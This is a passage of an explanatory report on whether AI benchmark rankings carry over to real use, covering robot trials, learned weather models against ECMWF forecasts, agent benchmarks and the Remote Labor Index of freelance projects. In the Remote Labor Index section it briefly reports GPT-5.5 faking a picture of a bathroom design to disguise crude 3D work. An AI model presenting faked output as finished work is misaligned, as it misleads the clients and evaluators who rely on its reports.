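World models also tend to make tasks look easier than they are. Some show an object rising with the gripper even when the gripper missed it. In *DreamTrue* (2026), the line fitted to an earlier world model's results implies that a control model with a true success rate of 10% would appear to succeed 18% of the time. DreamTrue's own world model cut the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 points, though this error was measured against an ordinary simulator instead of real robots.

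These errors can also change how control models rank. In *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026), some world models ranked Octo above OpenVLA, the reverse of the real order, when generating video with fewer processing steps. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a world model tuned on familiar control models may misrank a new one that gets into unfamiliar situations or benefits from an error in the predicted video.

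### What 20 trials can show

Physical trials have their own weakness, as there are usually few of them. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) notes that tests on real robots often consist of only 10 to 60 trials, frequently without reporting whether the difference between models could be due to chance.

Suppose a robot succeeds in 14 of 20 trials, or 70%. The Wilson interval, which works better than the simple standard error for small samples, is

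(*s* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *s* is the observed success rate, *n* is the number of trials and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With *s* = 0.7 and *n* = 20, the interval runs from 48% to 85%. The robot might fail about half the time or only about one time in seven.

When two robot models are each tested in 20 trials, a result of 14 successes against 12 is weak evidence that the first is better. Two models that both have a true success rate of 65% will differ by at least two successes in about six out of ten such comparisons. *Physical AI* (2026) calculates that reliably telling a model with a 60% success rate from one with a 70% rate takes about 356 trials per model. Many published differences between robot models are therefore small enough to be due to chance.

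Scores of zero are uncertain too. RoboDojo ran each model 10 times per physical task, and many models never succeeded. For 0 successes in 10 trials, the confidence interval for the success rate extends up to 28%. This interval assumes that the trials are independent, so it understates the uncertainty if a problem such as a badly mounted camera affects all of them.

Small samples also weaken the checks on simulators. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) compared its predictions with only five real trials per task and model, so the real success rates were rough estimates.

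### A larger physical comparison on four robots

*RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang et al., 2026) describes a much larger test, run in September and October 2026. Paid operators made 5,699 blind comparisons at 124 sites, including homes, food courts and factories. They used four kinds of robot, from a cheap single arm to a walking humanoid. The test covered five VLAs and three general-purpose models (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7).

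In 901 comparisons with the specialists, the general-purpose models made more progress in 394, less in 265, and tied in the rest. On average, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were ahead of the specialists by 12 and 11 percentage points of progress, while Grok 4.7 was 7.5 points behind.

But none of the eight models was reliable. When the researchers grouped the tasks by type, no model fully completed more than 13% of any group. The success rate was 30.7% on the tasks that operators rated easiest and 0.4% on the hardest.

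In a separate test, the researchers trained each VLA on 100 demonstrations of a task and then had it attempt the task 25 times. Success rates were far higher for some models. π0.5 averaged 84% on a one-armed robot and 94% on a two-armed one, but no model completed any task on the humanoid. As in LIBERO, the demonstrations came from the same robot and place as the test, so the high scores may not hold in another room.

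The first test did a poor job of predicting the results of the second. MolmoAct2 was the best of the five VLAs on every type of task in the first test, which involved no extra training. After extra training, π0.5 beat it by 30 points on one arm and 18 on another. MolmoAct2 may have had an advantage in the first test because, for two kinds of robot, all the VLAs had learned from the MolmoAct2 project's data.

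Rankings also changed from robot to robot. Nguyen and colleagues measured the agreement with Kendall's *W*, which is 1 if the ranking is the same on every robot. They found 0.24, and four unrelated rankings would average 0.25. π0.5 was still a fairly safe choice, since it came first on two robots and second on a third, 5 points behind the leader, a gap that could be due to chance.

The differences between tasks were often too large to be due to chance. On one arm, LingBot-VLA v2 opened a drawer in all 25 trials but never put a marker in its holder. MolmoAct2 placed the marker 22 times but never opened the drawer.

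## Weather models: benchmark gains checked against daily forecasts

Weather benchmarks are much easier to check against real use than benchmarks for chat assistants or robots, because anyone can compare yesterday's forecast with today's weather. By 2023, models trained on past weather were beating the leading physics-based model on benchmarks. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has run a model of this kind every day since February 2025. The average gains held up in daily use, but the models still tend to predict storms that are too weak, a problem that average scores did not show.

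### How a learned weather model works

Both kinds of model start from an analysis, an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) explains that the centre makes its analysis by combining a recent short-range forecast with observations from satellites, weather stations and aircraft. A physics-based model then divides the atmosphere into grid boxes and uses the equations of fluid flow to calculate how conditions in each box will change. It has to approximate anything smaller than a box, such as most clouds.

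A learned model is a neural network trained on decades of past weather to predict the next state from the current one. It typically predicts six hours ahead, then uses each prediction as the starting point for the next until it reaches the target day. This takes far less computation than a physics-based forecast. Rasp, Hoyer and colleagues (2023) report in *WeatherBench 2* that a 15-day run of ECMWF's physics-based model, the IFS, takes about 52 minutes on 64 large computers. GraphCast, a learned model from Google DeepMind, makes a forecast in about a minute on one chip.

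Learned models still depend on physics-based ones. Most learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that ECMWF made with an older version of its physics-based model, the IFS. In daily use, they also usually start from an estimate of current weather conditions that the IFS helped produce.

### WeatherBench 2

WeatherBench 2 comes from researchers at Google, which makes learned models, and at ECMWF, which makes the physics-based model they are trying to beat. It scores forecasts for 2020, a year that the developers kept out of training. GraphCast had learned from 1979 to 2019, and Pangu-Weather, from the Chinese company Huawei, from 1979 to 2017. Each model makes two forecasts a day, and the benchmark converts them all to the same coarse grid. The main metric is the root mean squared error:

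RMSE = √(Σ *w*(*f* − *o*)² / *N*)

Here *f* is the forecast value at one place and time, *o* is the value that occurred, *N* is the number of such pairs, and *w* is a weight that corrects for grid boxes being smaller near the poles.

Pangu-Weather and GraphCast had lower errors than HRES, the IFS's single most detailed run, on most of the main measures. ECMWF also runs the IFS 50 times from slightly different starting points to produce a set of forecasts called an ensemble. The learned models had lower errors than the ensemble average only for the first three to six days of the forecast. After that, the ensemble average had the lowest error.

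The benchmark was unrealistic in one important way because it let the learned models start from ERA5. For a forecast starting at midnight, ERA5 uses observations from up to nine hours later, while a live forecast can use only those from the next three hours. Rasp and colleagues cite a test in which GraphCast's error differed by up to 5% depending on how far past the start time ERA5's observations extended.

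To see how much this mattered, Rasp and colleagues included versions of both models that started from ECMWF's live analyses. GraphCast had some extra training on live analyses and Pangu-Weather had none, but both had scores very similar to their scores with ERA5. The unrealistic inputs therefore did little to inflate the average scores, although the choice of dataset matters much more for extreme weather.

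### ECMWF's daily record

ECMWF began running its own learned model, the AIFS, alongside the IFS on 25 February 2025. At the launch, ECMWF (2025) reported that the AIFS outperformed physics-based models by up to 20% and used about 1,000 times less energy per forecast. An ensemble version followed on 1 July.

The centre has since published results from daily use. The table combines figures from Haiden and Chevallier, in *Forecast performance 2025*, with more detailed ones on temperature from Haiden (2026), in *Medium-range forecast skill of 2m temperature in the IFS and AIFS*:

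| What the models forecast | AIFS compared with IFS |
|---|---|
| Most variables, several days ahead | Errors typically 5–15% lower |
| Rain and snow | About 10% better, worth half a day to a day of extra warning |
| Temperature near the ground, ensemble | Errors up to 15% lower |
| Large temperature errors outside the tropics in winter, ensemble | Typically 10–20% fewer |
| Temperature in mountainous areas in winter | Worse |
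| Position of tropical cyclones | Substantially better |
| Strength of tropical cyclones | Generally worse, because forecasts are too weak |

The typical gain is smaller than the "up to 20%" announced at launch, which described the best cases, but it is large for this field. Haiden finds that the IFS's temperature forecasts have improved by about 1% a year, so an extra 10% to 15% equals a decade or more of earlier progress. He checked the near-ground temperatures against weather station measurements, which matters because a model can match ECMWF's analysis well and still get the actual temperature wrong.

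These results support the benchmark's main finding, that learned models beat the IFS on average. They are much weaker evidence on whether the benchmark can be used to pick the best learned model, because the original comparison did not include the AIFS. ECMWF's member countries concluded in October 2025 that the AIFS performed about as well as several other learned models. They also noted that these models, including the AIFS, had lost a little skill over the previous year.

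ECMWF replaced both versions of the AIFS in May 2026. It says it trained the new ensemble version on ERA5 for 1979 to 2022 and then on live analyses for 2018 to 2024. The centre still runs the IFS, partly for its detail. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* lists the resolution of the IFS as 9 km, compared with 31 km for the AIFS.

### Why squared error rewards smooth forecasts

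The weak cyclones are a predictable result of how developers train and score many of these models. Take ten places in a row. The wind is 30 metres per second at place 5, where there is a storm, and 10 everywhere else. Three forecasts get the other eight places exactly right:

| Forecast | Wind at place 5 | Wind at place 6 | Sum of squared errors | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right strength, one place too far east | 10 | 30 | 800 | 8.9 |
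| No storm | 10 | 10 | 400 | 6.3 |
| Moderate wind at both places | 20 | 20 | 200 | 4.5 |

The first forecast is wrong by 20 at two places, because it misses the storm at place 5 and predicts one at place 6. The forecast of no storm is wrong only at place 5, so it scores better. But an emergency planner would much prefer the first forecast, because it warns of a dangerous storm nearby.

The third forecast scores best, although it contains no storm either. For any uncertain quantity *Y* and forecast *x*,

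average squared error = variance of *Y* + (*x* − mean of *Y*)²

A forecaster can't change the variance, so the *x* that minimises expected squared error is the mean. If the storm is equally likely to hit place 5 or place 6, the mean wind is 20 at both, even though the wind will never be 20 at either. Uncertainty grows with each day ahead, so minimising squared error tends to smooth later forecasts more.

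Rasp and colleagues saw this in their own benchmark. For Hurricane Laura in 2020, Pangu-Weather and GraphCast predicted the track fairly well but made the storm too weak, while HRES forecast it well up to five days ahead. For rain, HRES did best when the benchmark sorted days into dry, light rain and heavy rain, but squared error reversed the order of the models. ECMWF's *Known AIFS Single forecasting issues* lists overly smooth forecasts as one of the live model's faults and gives the same cause.

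An ensemble can avoid this because each of its members can contain a storm in a different place. The usual score for ensembles is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

CRPS = average |*X* − *o*| − ½ × average |*X* − *X*′|

where *X* and *X*′ are members picked at random and *o* is the value that occurred. Suppose half the members predict a wind of 30 at place 5 and half predict 10. Whichever occurs, the first average is 10 and the second is also 10, so the CRPS is 10 − 5 = 5. A single forecast of 20 gets 10, and lower is better. The score now favours showing both possibilities over blending them.

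### Record-breaking weather

Averages over a whole year also give little information about rare events, which do the most damage. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested the models on weather beyond anything in their training data. They found 162,751 heat values, 32,991 cold values and 53,345 wind values in 2020 that broke the local record for that month since 1979. Many of these came from neighbouring grid boxes in the same heatwave or storm, so there were far fewer separate events.

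HRES had lower errors on these records than the learned models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi at almost every forecast range. The further the weather went beyond the old record, the more the learned models underestimated it, as if their predictions had a soft upper limit. Results for 2018 were similar. Yet over 2020 as a whole, the same learned models mostly beat HRES.

Selecting only the records that occurred creates a problem, because a model that constantly predicts records is never penalised for false alarms. Zhang and colleagues recognised this and also examined the cases in which a model had predicted a record. HRES still came out ahead. But Zhang then worked on a second study that reached a different conclusion. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, compared four models on 2022, all starting from live analyses.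 Their results for heat imply these counts for every 100 records that occurred:

| Model | Records predicted correctly | Records missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 53 | 47 | 99 |
| GraphCast | 30 | 70 | 30 |
| Aurora | 27 | 73 | 11 |
| Pangu-Weather | 18 | 82 | 18 |

HRES correctly forecast twice as many records as Aurora, a learned model from Microsoft, but gave nine times as many false alarms. HRES generally scored better on a metric based only on the records that occurred. The learned models scored better in longer-range forecasts when the metric could penalise a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss.

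HRES caught 26 more heat records than Aurora but raised 88 more false alarms, so it is the better choice if missing a record does more than about 3.4 times as much harm as a false alarm. A city that can open cooling centres cheaply would probably choose HRES, but a factory that has to shut down for each warning might not.

A user could also correct a model that predicts records too rarely. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) tested how well models could do after such a correction. In most cases, the learned models showed more potential, and GraphCast generally beat HRES on monthly records even when it started from live analyses. The test measures potential because the correction used the test's own outcomes, which no forecaster has in advance.

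### Newer ensembles and the choice of "truth"

Developers have also changed how they train the models. GenCast and WeatherNext 2, both from Google, produce ensembles instead of a single smooth forecast. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares them with the IFS ensemble on heat over land in 2022. The learned models did not exist then, so their forecasts were made retrospectively, but they started from the analyses available at the time.

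| Ensemble | Improvement on the IFS in predicting heat records three days ahead (Brier score) | Heat records above every member's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| IFS | – | 39–45% |
| IFS with a statistical correction | 14% | 9–16% |
| GenCast | 21% | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 9–17% |

The corrected IFS is the fairer baseline, because weather services routinely correct a model's output before publishing a forecast. WeatherNext 2's lead over it is about half as large, with a Brier score roughly 12% better. The corrected IFS also misses about as few records as the learned models, but partly because it predicts records too often. The learned models' probabilities of a record were close to the actual frequency.

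GenCast and WeatherNext 2 have therefore closed the gap for heat, at least in this one year. Wessel and colleagues did not test wind, heavy rain or tropical cyclones, so their results do not overturn the findings on wind records or the AIFS's weak cyclones. KIT (2026), the German university where Zhang works, lists other possible remedies, such as adding simulated extremes to the training data and combining learned models with physics.

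The list of heat records depends on the dataset. For 2022, Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 heat records in ERA5 and 795,818 in ECMWF's live analyses, but only 317,268 were in both. The two datasets differ most in places such as mountains and coasts, where the live analyses show more detail.

The choice of reference dataset can reverse a ranking. *Beyond the record* (2026) scored two-day forecasts of heat records by F1, which counts both misses and false alarms. FuXi beat HRES by 0.48 to 0.29 when ERA5 was taken as the truth, but HRES won by 0.53 to 0.38 when the live analyses were used instead. Each model scored higher against the dataset closest to its own data. FuXi learned from ERA5, and HRES starts its forecasts from the live analyses.

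Wessel and colleagues found a similar effect. Their learned models had extra training on live analyses and lost most of their advantage when scored against ERA5, so they also checked the forecasts against thermometer readings from 5,778 weather stations. WeatherNext 2 beat the uncorrected IFS on station records by 10% three days ahead and by 19% three and a half days ahead, and GenCast beat it by 7% and 16%. The learned models still missed half of the station records, compared with 62% to 63% for the IFS. A user who needs forecasts for one town should expect far more misses than the scores on gridded data suggest.

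### Why the average scores carried over

Weather forecasting had several advantages that most new kinds of AI model lack, including an agreed outcome to check predictions against. People may disagree about which chat answer is better, but a thermometer reading doesn't depend on which model they prefer. There is less agreement about rain and local extremes, where measurements are sparse or datasets conflict, and model rankings were also least stable in those areas.

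Weather forecasting also has a constant supply of new test data. Nobody can train a model on next week's weather, so a live forecast rules out contamination. ECMWF runs a competition called the AI Weather Quest, in which teams submit forecasts every week for conditions some weeks ahead, and ECMWF scores them once the weather has happened. ECMWF (2026) reports that 42 teams took part in the first year. A developer can still tune a model to 2020, the WeatherBench 2 test year, after seeing its score, but a few months of live forecasts would show whether the gain applied only to that year.

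People who did not build the models could also check them. University researchers used public forecast archives to test Google's and Huawei's models, and found the problem with extremes. ECMWF is less independent when it evaluates the AIFS, since it built both that model and the IFS. But it publishes faults as well as gains, and a committee from its member countries, whose weather services use the forecasts, reviews the results every year.

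Finally, new models had to beat the IFS, a strong baseline that forecasters already relied on, so a lead over it means more than a lead over a weak model built for the comparison. But Haiden shows that Germany's weather service forecasts temperature near the ground better than the IFS for the first four days, mainly because it keeps adjusting its model to recent errors. A buyer who needs temperatures for the next few days should therefore compare a learned model with the German forecasts too.

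## How far rankings carry over to other tests and to paid work

General-purpose language models have no daily record of real results like the one for weather models, so researchers have compared benchmark rankings with rankings on other benchmarks, hidden test cases and real freelance projects. Benchmarks separate strong models from weak ones well, but they rank the top models less reliably. A score alone rarely shows how much real work a model can finish.

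### One common factor

The best argument for benchmarks is that models that score well on one test tend to score well on very different ones. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks of the same type, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 between benchmarks of different types. If mathematics scores help predict which model is better at programming, they may also help predict which is better at tasks that no benchmark covers.

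Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to describe each model's ability with a single number. They assumed that scores follow

score = σ(*α*(*C* − *D*))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *α* sets how steeply scores rise with capability. The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^−*x*) climbs from 0 to 1 in an S-shaped curve, so a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. They fitted this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, it explained 71% of the variation on average, and on those with more than 40 it explained 81%. The same scores went into the fitting, so this is easier than predicting new ones.

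Ho and colleagues ran a harder check using METR's "time horizon", the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a person. They fitted a line relating their capability number to time horizon on about 60% of the models and tested it on the rest. The capability number explained 85% of the variation in time horizons (on a logarithmic scale). Single benchmarks typically did worse, with a median of 62% among the 18 that had enough data. Time horizons also come from test tasks, though, so this check still compares one kind of test with another.

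Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models. That sum captured about half the variation, and all its weights were positive, so models that did well on one benchmark tended to do well on the others. The true share may be lower, because Epoch AI filled in missing scores using similar models' scores, which probably makes the data look more uniform.

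A second, much weaker component separated models that were good at agent tasks from models that were better at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models at one end were all Anthropic's and the five at the other were all OpenAI's. Ho and colleagues similarly found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than its overall capability predicted, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which includes images. A buyer who wants a coding agent would therefore miss useful information by looking only at the overall score.

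Epoch AI offers two explanations for the common factor. One underlying ability may improve performance on everything, or developers may be improving many separate abilities at the same time because customers want them all. Scores would rise together in both cases, but in the second case a model could fail at a job its developer had never worked on. Epoch AI sees the pattern in Anthropic's models as slight evidence for separate abilities.

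This uncertainty matters more for new kinds of model, because all these analyses cover general-purpose language models. Makers of decision models often train them for a narrower range of tasks. When Li and Wagle trained a small model to sort customer messages, its score rose on Banking77 and fell on JevBench, which would not happen if a single ability determined both scores.

### Why rankings are more robust than scores

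Ndzomga argues that ranking models requires weaker assumptions than measuring their absolute ability. Grading errors that affect every agent alike leave the order unchanged, so a ranking can be right even if nobody knows what a score of 60% means in practice.

Ndzomga used a subset of tasks from each of eight agent benchmarks to predict results on the full benchmark. With the best way of choosing tasks, the rank correlation between predicted and actual results stayed between 0.90 and 0.96 under five kinds of check, including new harnesses and newer agents. The subset explained 90% of the variation in scores in the easiest check, but 54% in the hardest. Tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents had passed gave the most reliable rankings. The hardest tasks gave the least reliable ones because nearly every agent failed them.

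These figures show how well part of a benchmark predicts the whole, so agreement with real work is probably lower. The argument also fails when errors affect some models more than others, as they did when WebArena's rules ranked Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o.

### Restricted range

As with robot simulators, the correlation also depends on how much the models differ. The scores in this table are invented:

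| Model | Benchmark score | Success in real use |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 61% |
| B | 89% | 66% |
| C | 88% | 63% |
| D | 87% | 64% |
| E | 75% | 50% |
| F | 62% | 41% |
| G | 48% | 30% |
| H | 30% | 18% |

The rank correlation is 0.83 across all eight models but −0.4 among the top four, a problem statisticians call restricted range. A buyer who picks A gets the worst of those four. The four weaker models produce the high overall correlation because almost any sensible test would put them at the bottom, but a buyer looking for the best model would not choose them anyway.

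Real comparisons have the same weakness. Epoch AI notes that METR's time horizons cover models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and benchmarks will nearly always agree on the order of models that far apart. In Ho and colleagues' data, the ten most capable models were within about 0.2 units of each other, while the best models were improving by 0.55 units a year, so the top ten covered only about four months of progress. Small differences in prompts or training can change the order of models that close together.

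### Agreement between agent benchmarks

Agent benchmarks agree less consistently. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) describes a study called Exgentic, which ran five agent designs and five language models on six benchmarks without customising the agents for each one. The rank correlations between those benchmarks ranged from 0.32 to 0.85, according to *Beyond Static Leaderboards*. If scores are roughly normally distributed, two benchmarks with a correlation of 0.85 put about 83% of pairs of systems in the same order, and two with a correlation of 0.32 agree on about 61%, compared with 50% by guessing.

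Benchmarks rank models more similarly when their tasks are similar. *AgentVQA* (2026), a benchmark of the visual skills that agents need, had rank correlations of 0.67 with the image questions of MMMU-Pro, 0.59 with GPQA-Diamond and 0.44 with ChartQA-Pro, which tests chart reading. Its spatial planning section correlated at 0.895 with SpatialWorld, an interactive benchmark in a matching area, across 12 models. The contrast may be somewhat exaggerated, because the three lower figures come from samples of only 150 to 250 questions and the highest is one of several comparisons with SpatialWorld.

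### From public to hidden tests

A competition gives a more direct test, because organisers can score the same entries on tasks the entrants have never seen. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) examines one in which 149 teams registered to build agents for industrial maintenance. Teams improved how the agent planned its work in one track and how it carried out a given plan in the other. The organisers scored entries on 11 public scenarios and then on 11 hidden ones with unfamiliar types of equipment.

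| Track | Teams | Average public score | Average hidden score | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 20 | 54.0% | 42.7% | 0.69 |
| Execution | 13 | 54.5% | 53.2% | −0.13 |

In the execution track, the average score barely moved, but the teams' ranking changed a lot. The public leader dropped from 72.7% to 45.5%, and two teams rose from 45.5% to 63.6%, though with 11 scenarios these are changes of only three and two scenarios. With only 13 teams, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.64 to 0.45. All teams had to use the same language model, Llama 3 70B, so their agents were probably much more alike than competing products would be. The result shows that a small public test can't rank similar agents, but it is weak evidence about larger tests of different models.

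The overall winner also depended on the scoring weights. Patel and colleagues tried 80 combinations of two scoring choices, and the official winner stayed first in only 44% of them.

*Beyond Static Leaderboards*, which Patel also led, proposes checking rankings against new tasks of the same kind, tasks from a different area, and reworded requests. It treats a rank correlation below 0.85 on at least two of these checks as a sign that rankings don't carry over well. It reports that on one maintenance benchmark, the pass rate was 84.1% for bearings and 42.7% for motors, and that vague requests like those of real operators cut the pass rate from 80.6% to 48.6%. But the proposed checks only compare tests with other tests, and the paper has no data on outcomes such as false alarms or how often operators overrule an agent.

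### OWE-Bench and unfamiliar cases

*OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) measures the drop in score from visible to hidden cases on much longer tasks. It tested 14 models on 26 engineering tasks, such as speeding up a database or designing an aircraft, with 4 to 18 hours for each. The models could use example cases to develop their solutions, but their final scores came from cases they never saw. On 21 of the tasks, the researchers scored the same solutions on both the example and hidden cases.

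Every model scored higher on the visible cases than on the hidden ones, by 18 points on average. The three strongest models averaged 48 on the hidden cases but would have averaged 64 if scored on the visible ones. When the researchers asked the models to predict their hidden scores, their predictions were 21 points too high on average.

The ranking of the models stayed mostly the same, with a rank correlation of 0.96 between visible and hidden scores. However, the models again varied widely, with overall scores from 1% to 55%. The main exception was Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which would have moved from eighth place to fifth if only visible cases had counted. In two tasks that involved rebuilding 3D parts from drawings or scans, it came first on the visible parts but seventh and eighth on the hidden ones.

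Visible scores were also less useful for choosing among one model's eight attempts at a task. Picking the attempt with the best visible score achieved about half the improvement that a perfect choice would have. This worked worst where the hidden cases tested something new. In one task, the model had to write a program that detects faulty bearings on unfamiliar machines. Every attempt got a perfect score on the visible data, so those scores could not be used to tell which attempt would work on other machines. Across the 21 tasks, the more the visible scores overstated performance, the less they helped in choosing an attempt (rank correlation of −0.81).

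The time limit also changed the ranking of models. GPT-6 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 by 5 to 7 points when both had an eighth of the full time or less. They were level at a quarter of the time, and Claude Fable 5.2 led by 10 points at the full limit. A buyer who needs an answer in half an hour might therefore prefer GPT-6 Astra, even though it scored lower at the full limit.

All these scores come from unusually hard tasks, because Cole and colleagues rejected tasks that leading models already handled well. The 18-point drop may be larger or smaller in ordinary engineering work.

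### Paid freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to paid work. It collects 240 projects in areas such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Most are past jobs that freelancers on Upwork sold to the researchers. Each project includes the client's brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

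An AI agent gets the brief and the files. Evaluators then compare its work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The main score, the automation rate, is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports that three evaluators judge each project by majority vote, with 94.4% agreement. That figure is weak evidence that the judgments are reliable, because nearly all the early work failed. Two evaluators who each passed a random 2.5% of projects would agree 95% of the time.

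The index is still a benchmark. The briefs are real, but no client received or paid for the AI's work. It also leaves out jobs whose results take months to judge and jobs that require conversation with a client, which is a large part of many freelance jobs.

Human evaluation is expensive, so the index's makers tried an automated judge. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the judge's ranking of models had a correlation of 0.90 with the human ranking. But the judge gave GPT-5.5 17.9% and Claude Opus 4.8 18.8%, while people gave them 6.3% and 8.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom design, and a judge had to open the 3D file to notice that the actual 3D model was crude.

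At launch in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or 6 projects out of 240. Others completed between 2 and 5, so the first ranking was mostly chance. By November 2026 the best score was 41.3%, and the index could separate at least some of the leading models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists these results:

| Model | Remote Labor Index | FrontierCode 2.0 | FrontierSWE v2 | OSWorld 2.1, partial score | Humanity's Last Exam, with tools |
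|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 49.1% | 69.9% | 89.3% | 74.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 45.5% | 62.3% | 87.2% | 67.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 42.8% | 65.5% | 79.5% | 57.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% | 32.4% | 56.3% | 83.5% | 65.6% |

A buyer using any of the four benchmarks would have picked the model that did best on the freelance projects. FrontierCode ranks the models in the same order as the index, and the other three each have a rank correlation of 0.8 with it. With only four models, a correlation of at least 0.8 would arise by chance one time in six. The benchmarks differ on whether Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra is better, and the index can't settle the question because the two are only about one project apart. Anthropic also chose which benchmarks to list, and its own model leads on these four.

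The benchmarks were much less informative about the size of the lead. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 2 to 8 points higher than Claude Opus 5.5 on the four benchmarks but completed almost twice as many freelance projects.

### Why the gap is not fixed

In late 2025, models with high benchmark scores could complete almost no freelance projects to a professional standard, but a year later this was no longer true. Any claim about the gap between benchmark scores and paid work therefore needs a date and the names of the models.

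Under Ho and colleagues' formula, such a gap can close quickly. In an invented example, two tests both have a slope of 3, with difficulties of 1 and 3. A model with a capability of 2 scores 95% on the easier test and 5% on the harder one. If its capability rises to 3, its score rises by less than 5 points on the easier test but reaches 50% on the harder one. The initial low score on the harder test therefore did not mean that the easier one measured something irrelevant. However, the rise on the Remote Labor Index is also compatible with the tests measuring separate abilities, since developers may have trained their models specifically for this kind of work.

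Better models explain only part of the rise. Scale Labs lists a spending limit of $30 per project at launch. By July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety, the limit was $50 for most models and $150 for Claude Fable 5, which scored 15.8%. Agents also had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent that criticised their drafts. A company that uses a newer model without this setup may see less improvement than the scores suggest.

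The best model succeeds on only 41.3% of projects, and a buyer can't avoid the failures by giving it shorter jobs. In the July results, the Center for AI Safety found that models were no less successful on projects that take a professional longer. Models could take minutes to finish some digital art and coding work that would take a person hours, but they failed at transcribing music, which a skilled person can do quickly.

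## What a real-world comparison of competing models must show

Buyers choosing between models need to know which one would give better results in their own work, and whether the improvement is worth its cost. Even the Remote Labor Index can't show this, because no client ever used the AI's work. To show it, a comparison has to follow real tasks through to their results. The best examples come from medicine, where researchers already tested new treatments this way.

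### Designing the comparison

A company that wants a model to read suppliers' invoices and approve payments should compare models on a random sample of every invoice that arrived over a few months, including blurred scans and invoices in foreign languages. The sample should be random because people who choose examples by hand tend to pick tidy ones.

The company may want extra examples of a rare type of invoice, but it then has to weight the results by each type's actual share. Suppose 5% of its invoices are foreign, and a model gets 10% of those wrong and 2% of the rest. If half the sample is foreign, the model's error rate is 6% in the sample but 2.4% on the company's actual mix.

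The company also has to decide what counts as success. The goal is for the right supplier to get the right amount on time, though it is easier to count how many fields a model reads correctly. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* reviews 28 deployments that had poor results despite good scores. Several went wrong because developers measured a convenient stand-in for the real goal. For example, one American algorithm used patients' predicted costs to judge who needed extra care. At the same risk score, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients, so cost was a poor measure of need.

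Other developers in the review measured only immediate results, such as how many assignments students completed with AI, rather than what the students could later do without it. In other cases, a good average hid failures in particular groups or places. The invoice company could guard against both problems by measuring again after a few months and reporting results for foreign invoices separately.

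The review can't show how often benchmarks mislead, because it includes only cases where they did. Many of the systems also predate generative AI. The paper gives the number of cases as 28, 25 and 24 in different places.

Each model should get the same invoices, tools, time limit and spending limit. The limits should match those of the real job, because they can change the ranking, as the time limit did on OWE-Bench's engineering tasks. Testers should put equal effort into adjusting each model's prompts, using invoices they leave out of the final test.

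The comparison should also include the company's present process, a cheap older model and a careful person. If the company leaves out its present process, it can learn which new model is best but not whether to switch. The older model shows whether the new kind of model adds anything, and the person shows how many invoices are unclear even to a careful reader. Epic's hospital warning system for sepsis, an example from the review, shows why the present process matters. The system missed 67% of cases, and even the cases it caught would be of little benefit if doctors were already treating those patients.

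Graders should not know which model or person produced an answer, as in RoboArena's robot trials. A model can give different answers for the same invoice on different days, so testers should run part of the sample several times to see how much the answers vary, though these repeats can't replace a larger sample.

The testers should write down the main outcome, the sample size and the analysis before seeing any results. Otherwise they can pick whichever result looks best. If they compare two equally good models on 20 independent measures, the chance that at least one difference looks significant at the usual 5% level is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

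### Past cases, silent running and randomized trials

Testers can run such a comparison in three ways:

| Method | What it can establish | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Replaying past cases | How often each model is right on cases with known answers | Recent changes in the work, and how people use the answers |
| Running silently beside the present process | Accuracy, speed and reliability on current cases | Whether people act on the answers, and whether results improve |
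| Randomized trial | Whether using the model changes the results | Effects too small or too slow for the trial to detect |

Replaying past cases is the cheapest way to compare models, and any number of models can be tested on the same cases. But the records include only the outcomes of decisions people made. A bank doesn't know whether the applicants it refused would have repaid their loans, so it can't tell whether a model that would have accepted them is right.

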